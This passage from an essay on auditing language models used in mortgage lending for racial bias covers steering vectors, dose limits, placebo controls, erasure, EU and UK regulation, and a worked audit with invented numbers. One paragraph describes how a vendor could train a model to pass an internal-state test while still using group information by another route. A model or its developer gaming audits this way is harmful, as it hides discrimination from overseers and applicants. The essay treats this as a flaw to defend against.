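Tripathy and Buckmann link their proposal to Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. Assessing loan applications is one of the high-risk uses (Euronews, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) delayed the rules for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly after that date.

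The regulation leaves the bias duties in place, but they support internal testing less than the mortgage paper implies. Article 10 sets standards for the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. Matched applications are testing data, so an output audit fits the article well. A regulator could still accept steering as a way to detect bias, but would have to justify this because the article does not mention internal states.

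The regulation also moves the rules on sensitive personal data into a new Article 4a. A provider may use data such as applicants' race to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. This condition favours audits with invented applicants, because an auditor can build a group difference vector from names without knowing the race of any real person.

The link to British regulation is weaker. Tripathy and Buckmann cite the emphasis on transparency, explainability and fairness in *DP5/22* (2022), a discussion paper published jointly by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The follow-up, the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), summarises 54 responses and makes no policy proposals. About half of those who answered the question on metrics considered consumer outcomes the most important thing to measure. One respondent recommended several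 complementary metrics for every use of AI, which is closer to dual-layer testing.

British regulators have since chosen not to write rules specifically for AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they think existing frameworks already apply, including the Consumer Duty and the guidance on managing model risk. In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice in three areas. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists these as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA describes its approach as focused on outcomes. A British lender could therefore offer internal tests as supporting evidence, but what happens to customers would carry the most weight.

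### A pass mark needs a dose limit

A rule that injected vectors must not change outcomes is of little use unless it specifies the dose. If the read-out is linear, only a vector exactly at right angles to the read-out direction would pass at every dose, whether the vector represents a demographic group, a county, an income or nothing in particular.

An auditor can base the limit on ordinary applications. Each one has some component along μ, and this component varies with the name and the other facts on the form. The limit should keep nearly all steered states within the range of, say, 99 per cent of unsteered ones. A pass mark could then be

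|A(α) − A(0)| ≤ t, for every α between −α_max and α_max

where A is the approval rate and t is a tolerance that the auditor fixes in advance. Placebo vectors of equal length help to interpret a failure. If they also exceed the tolerance, the model is fragile in general. If only the group vector does, the problem is more likely to concern the group.

The choice of layers can also determine the result. If the auditor identifies decision-critical layers by finding where the group vector flips decisions, any model that has such layers fails by definition. The auditor can avoid this by selecting the layers with a credit-score vector instead. The auditor also has to check that the steered model still answers the question. Llama-3.1 became incoherent under steering, so an audit that counted only flips could have passed it.

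A vendor that knows the vector and layer in advance could also prepare for the test by training its model so that the vector at that layer doesn't affect its decisions, while group information still affects them by another route. The auditor should therefore choose some of the names and layers after the vendor submits the model.

### Access and legitimate uses

Internal tests require the model's weights or the vendor's cooperation. Karvonen and Marks, for example, tested the decisions of commercial models but edited the internal states of open-weight models only. Lenders that buy AI often lack even basic information about it. Respondents to the Bank of England complained that suppliers don't always provide enough information for effective governance. The FCA consulted around 140 firms during 2025. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance*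 (2026), it said that assessing suppliers' AI against a firm's own risk framework is a challenge.

European law may help secure access to a model's internal states. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its underlying model to agree in writing on the necessary technical access, and the European Union has made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The duty covers general-purpose models even when their licence is open-source. But the agreement has to provide only the access that compliance requires, so if Article 10 does not require steering tests, a supplier could argue that it need not give access to its model's internal states.

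Another objection is that group information can have legitimate uses. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should eliminate it, since it may support personalisation or improve performance on related tasks. For example, a lender might want a model that can recognise when a draft policy would exclude a particular community. Such uses are a good argument against banning the representation, but not against limiting its effect on loan decisions.

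Even that narrower rule is harder to apply to some attributes, such as age. An age vector may encode how many years an applicant has until retirement, which a lender may be allowed to consider for a 30-year loan. A model that used this information lawfully could fail the test. The auditor would first have to separate the permitted information from the rest, for instance by comparing applicants of different ages with the same expected income over the term of the loan.

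### What the fragility evidence leaves out

Tripathy and Buckmann's findings support the robustness requirement. They report that rewording the instructions and very lightly retraining the mortgage model each produced racial gaps in its decisions. They take this as evidence that the model's fairness depends on suppressing racial associations that remain in the model.

The retraining result doesn't establish that the model already associated race with credit, because a model without that association could learn the same link between names and loans. A model that can read names can already tell the two lists apart, and retraining that rewards different decisions for the two lists teaches it to link the names to loan decisions.

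The missing control is the same retraining on a neutral feature of names, such as whether a first name ends in a vowel, with lists balanced for race and gender. The feature should be about as easy to read from the model's internal states as race is, because otherwise a smaller gap could just mean that the model has trouble detecting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the racial gap is 30 points and the gap between vowel and consonant endings is 28. The experiment would then show little more than that the model can read names and learn from examples. If the neutral gap were only 5 points, the model would be much more prone to act on race than on a comparable feature. Retraining against White-associated names would then show whether this tendency works against one group in particular. Tripathy and Buckmann report neither control.

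The reworded instructions are better evidence of an existing association, because they named neither race and the model itself had to connect the names with creditworthiness. But the search covered only instructions that would disadvantage applicants with Black-associated names. An equal search for instructions that favor those applicants might have found equally large gaps, which would show that instructions can easily shift the model's decisions in either direction.

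Open-weight models probably can't meet a requirement to be robust to retraining, since anyone who controls the weights can teach the model a new rule. It would be more practical to require anyone who changes the instructions or the weights to repeat the audit.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a lender wants a 40-layer model to recommend which mortgages to approve, and gives an auditor full access to the model. All the numbers in this example are invented. The auditor chooses 100 names per group and sets a tolerance of 1 percentage point for the gap in approval rates.

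The first test uses 4,000 matched pairs on a simple form. In 44 pairs the model approves only the applicant with the White-associated name, and in 36 only the applicant with the Black-associated name:

gap = (44 − 36) / 4,000 = 0.20 percentage points

standard error = √(80 − 8²/4,000) / 4,000 ≈ 0.22 points

95% interval = 0.20 ± 0.44, or −0.24 to +0.64 points

The whole interval lies within the tolerance, which is positive evidence that the rates are nearly equal. The interval widens only slightly when the auditor recalculates it by resampling names instead of pairs.

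Relative divergence, the length of μ as a percentage of the length of the internal state, is 1.5 per cent at layer 20. It is 0.4 per cent for vectors from names of the same race and 1.6 per cent for a vector from two counties. The two lists of names shift the internal state systematically, but no more than the county does.

For the dose curve, the spread of ordinary applications along μ gives a limit of α = 4. The auditor steers at layer 20 with μ and with 40 placebo vectors of the same length, and adds α = 40 for comparison with the mortgage study:

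| α | Change in average margin, group vector | Range across placebo vectors | Change in approval rate, group vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.02 to +0.02 | −0.15 points |
| 4 | −0.12 | −0.08 to +0.08 | −0.6 points |
| 40 | −2.8 | −3.1 to −0.9 | −27 points |

For values of α up to the limit, the group vector μ has a larger effect than any placebo, which would happen by chance about one time in 41. The effect is therefore probably specific to the group difference, but it is small enough to pass. At α = 40, every vector pushes the model towards denial, and some placebos push harder than μ, so the 27-point drop is not evidence about race.

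The auditor then measures the swap ceiling. Changing a White-associated name to a Black-associated one lowers the margin by 0.04 on average, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.06. Individual margins move much more, typically by about 0.5 in either direction. Swapping names associated with the same race moves them by 0.48, so most of the 80 changed decisions probably reflect sensitivity to names in general. This sensitivity is still a defect, because a loan decision should not depend on the applicant's name.

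Patching the last token's state at layer 20 reproduces an estimated 70 per cent of the swap's effect across individual pairs. Since most of that effect isn't racial, the figure reflects how the model handles names. The racial part could pass through different parts of the model, and because it averages only 0.04, the auditor would need many more pairs to trace it.

To erase the group direction, the auditor sets the component along it to its midpoint at every layer and token. The average gap in margins shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01, while the same edit along placebo directions leaves it at 0.04. The overall approval rate changes by 0.3 points, so the edit does little other damage. Erasing the direction at one layer at a time creates no new gap, and the auditor finds no sign of paths that cancel each other out.

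Finally, the auditor repeats the tests in realistic contexts, which should match the job the model will do. That job may not be deciding on loans from a short form. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict credit risk from tables of data less well than established methods, so several studies suggest combining the two. In this example, the lender's real prompt includes its lending policy and an adviser's notes. With it, the model approves only the applicant with the White-associated name in 230 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in 130. The gap is 2.5 points, with an interval of 1.6 to 3.4, and the model fails.

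Margins help explain why. The average effect of the name has grown from 0.04 to 0.25, about six times as much, and twice as many applications now lie close to the threshold. Together these account for a gap 12.5 times as large as before. Erasing the group direction reduces it to 0.4 points, against 2.4 for placebo directions, so the lender has a possible remedy to test further. The auditor also asks for a score from 0 to 9 in place of a letter, to make sure that the gap doesn't depend on the answer format. (In the mortgage study, Gemma's scores in this format rose with credit scores, as they should.)

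The simple form gave little warning of this failure. The output test on the lender's own prompt found it, and the internal tests then helped to locate its source. The auditor's report could word the results as follows:

| Test | The auditor may write | The auditor may not write |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | On the simple form, approval rates for the two sets of names differ by less than 1 point. | The model does not use race. |
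| Relative divergence | Internal states differ systematically between the two sets of names. | The model is biased internally. |
| Dose curve | Within the ordinary range, the group vector affects margins more than the placebos do, but changes approvals by less than 1 point. | Adding a racial signal reverses most approvals, so the model is hiding a prejudice. |
| Swap ceiling | Changing the name moves individual margins, almost as much within groups as between them. | The 80 changed decisions are 80 cases of racial discrimination. |
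| Patching share | About 70 per cent of a name's effect on the margin has reached the last token by layer 20. | Layer 20 is where the model uses race. |
| Erasure | The small average gap in margins on the simple form depends mostly on the erased direction. | The edited model is blind to race. |
| Realistic context | With the lender's prompt, Black-associated names reduce approvals by 1.6 to 3.4 points. | The model disadvantages Black applicants in every use, or the edit makes it fair in every use. |

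These conclusions apply only to the model version and prompts audited. If the lender rewrites its policy or the vendor updates the weights, the auditor should first repeat the output test on the new prompt or model, because it takes few resources, needs no access to the model's internals and measures the gap applicants would face.
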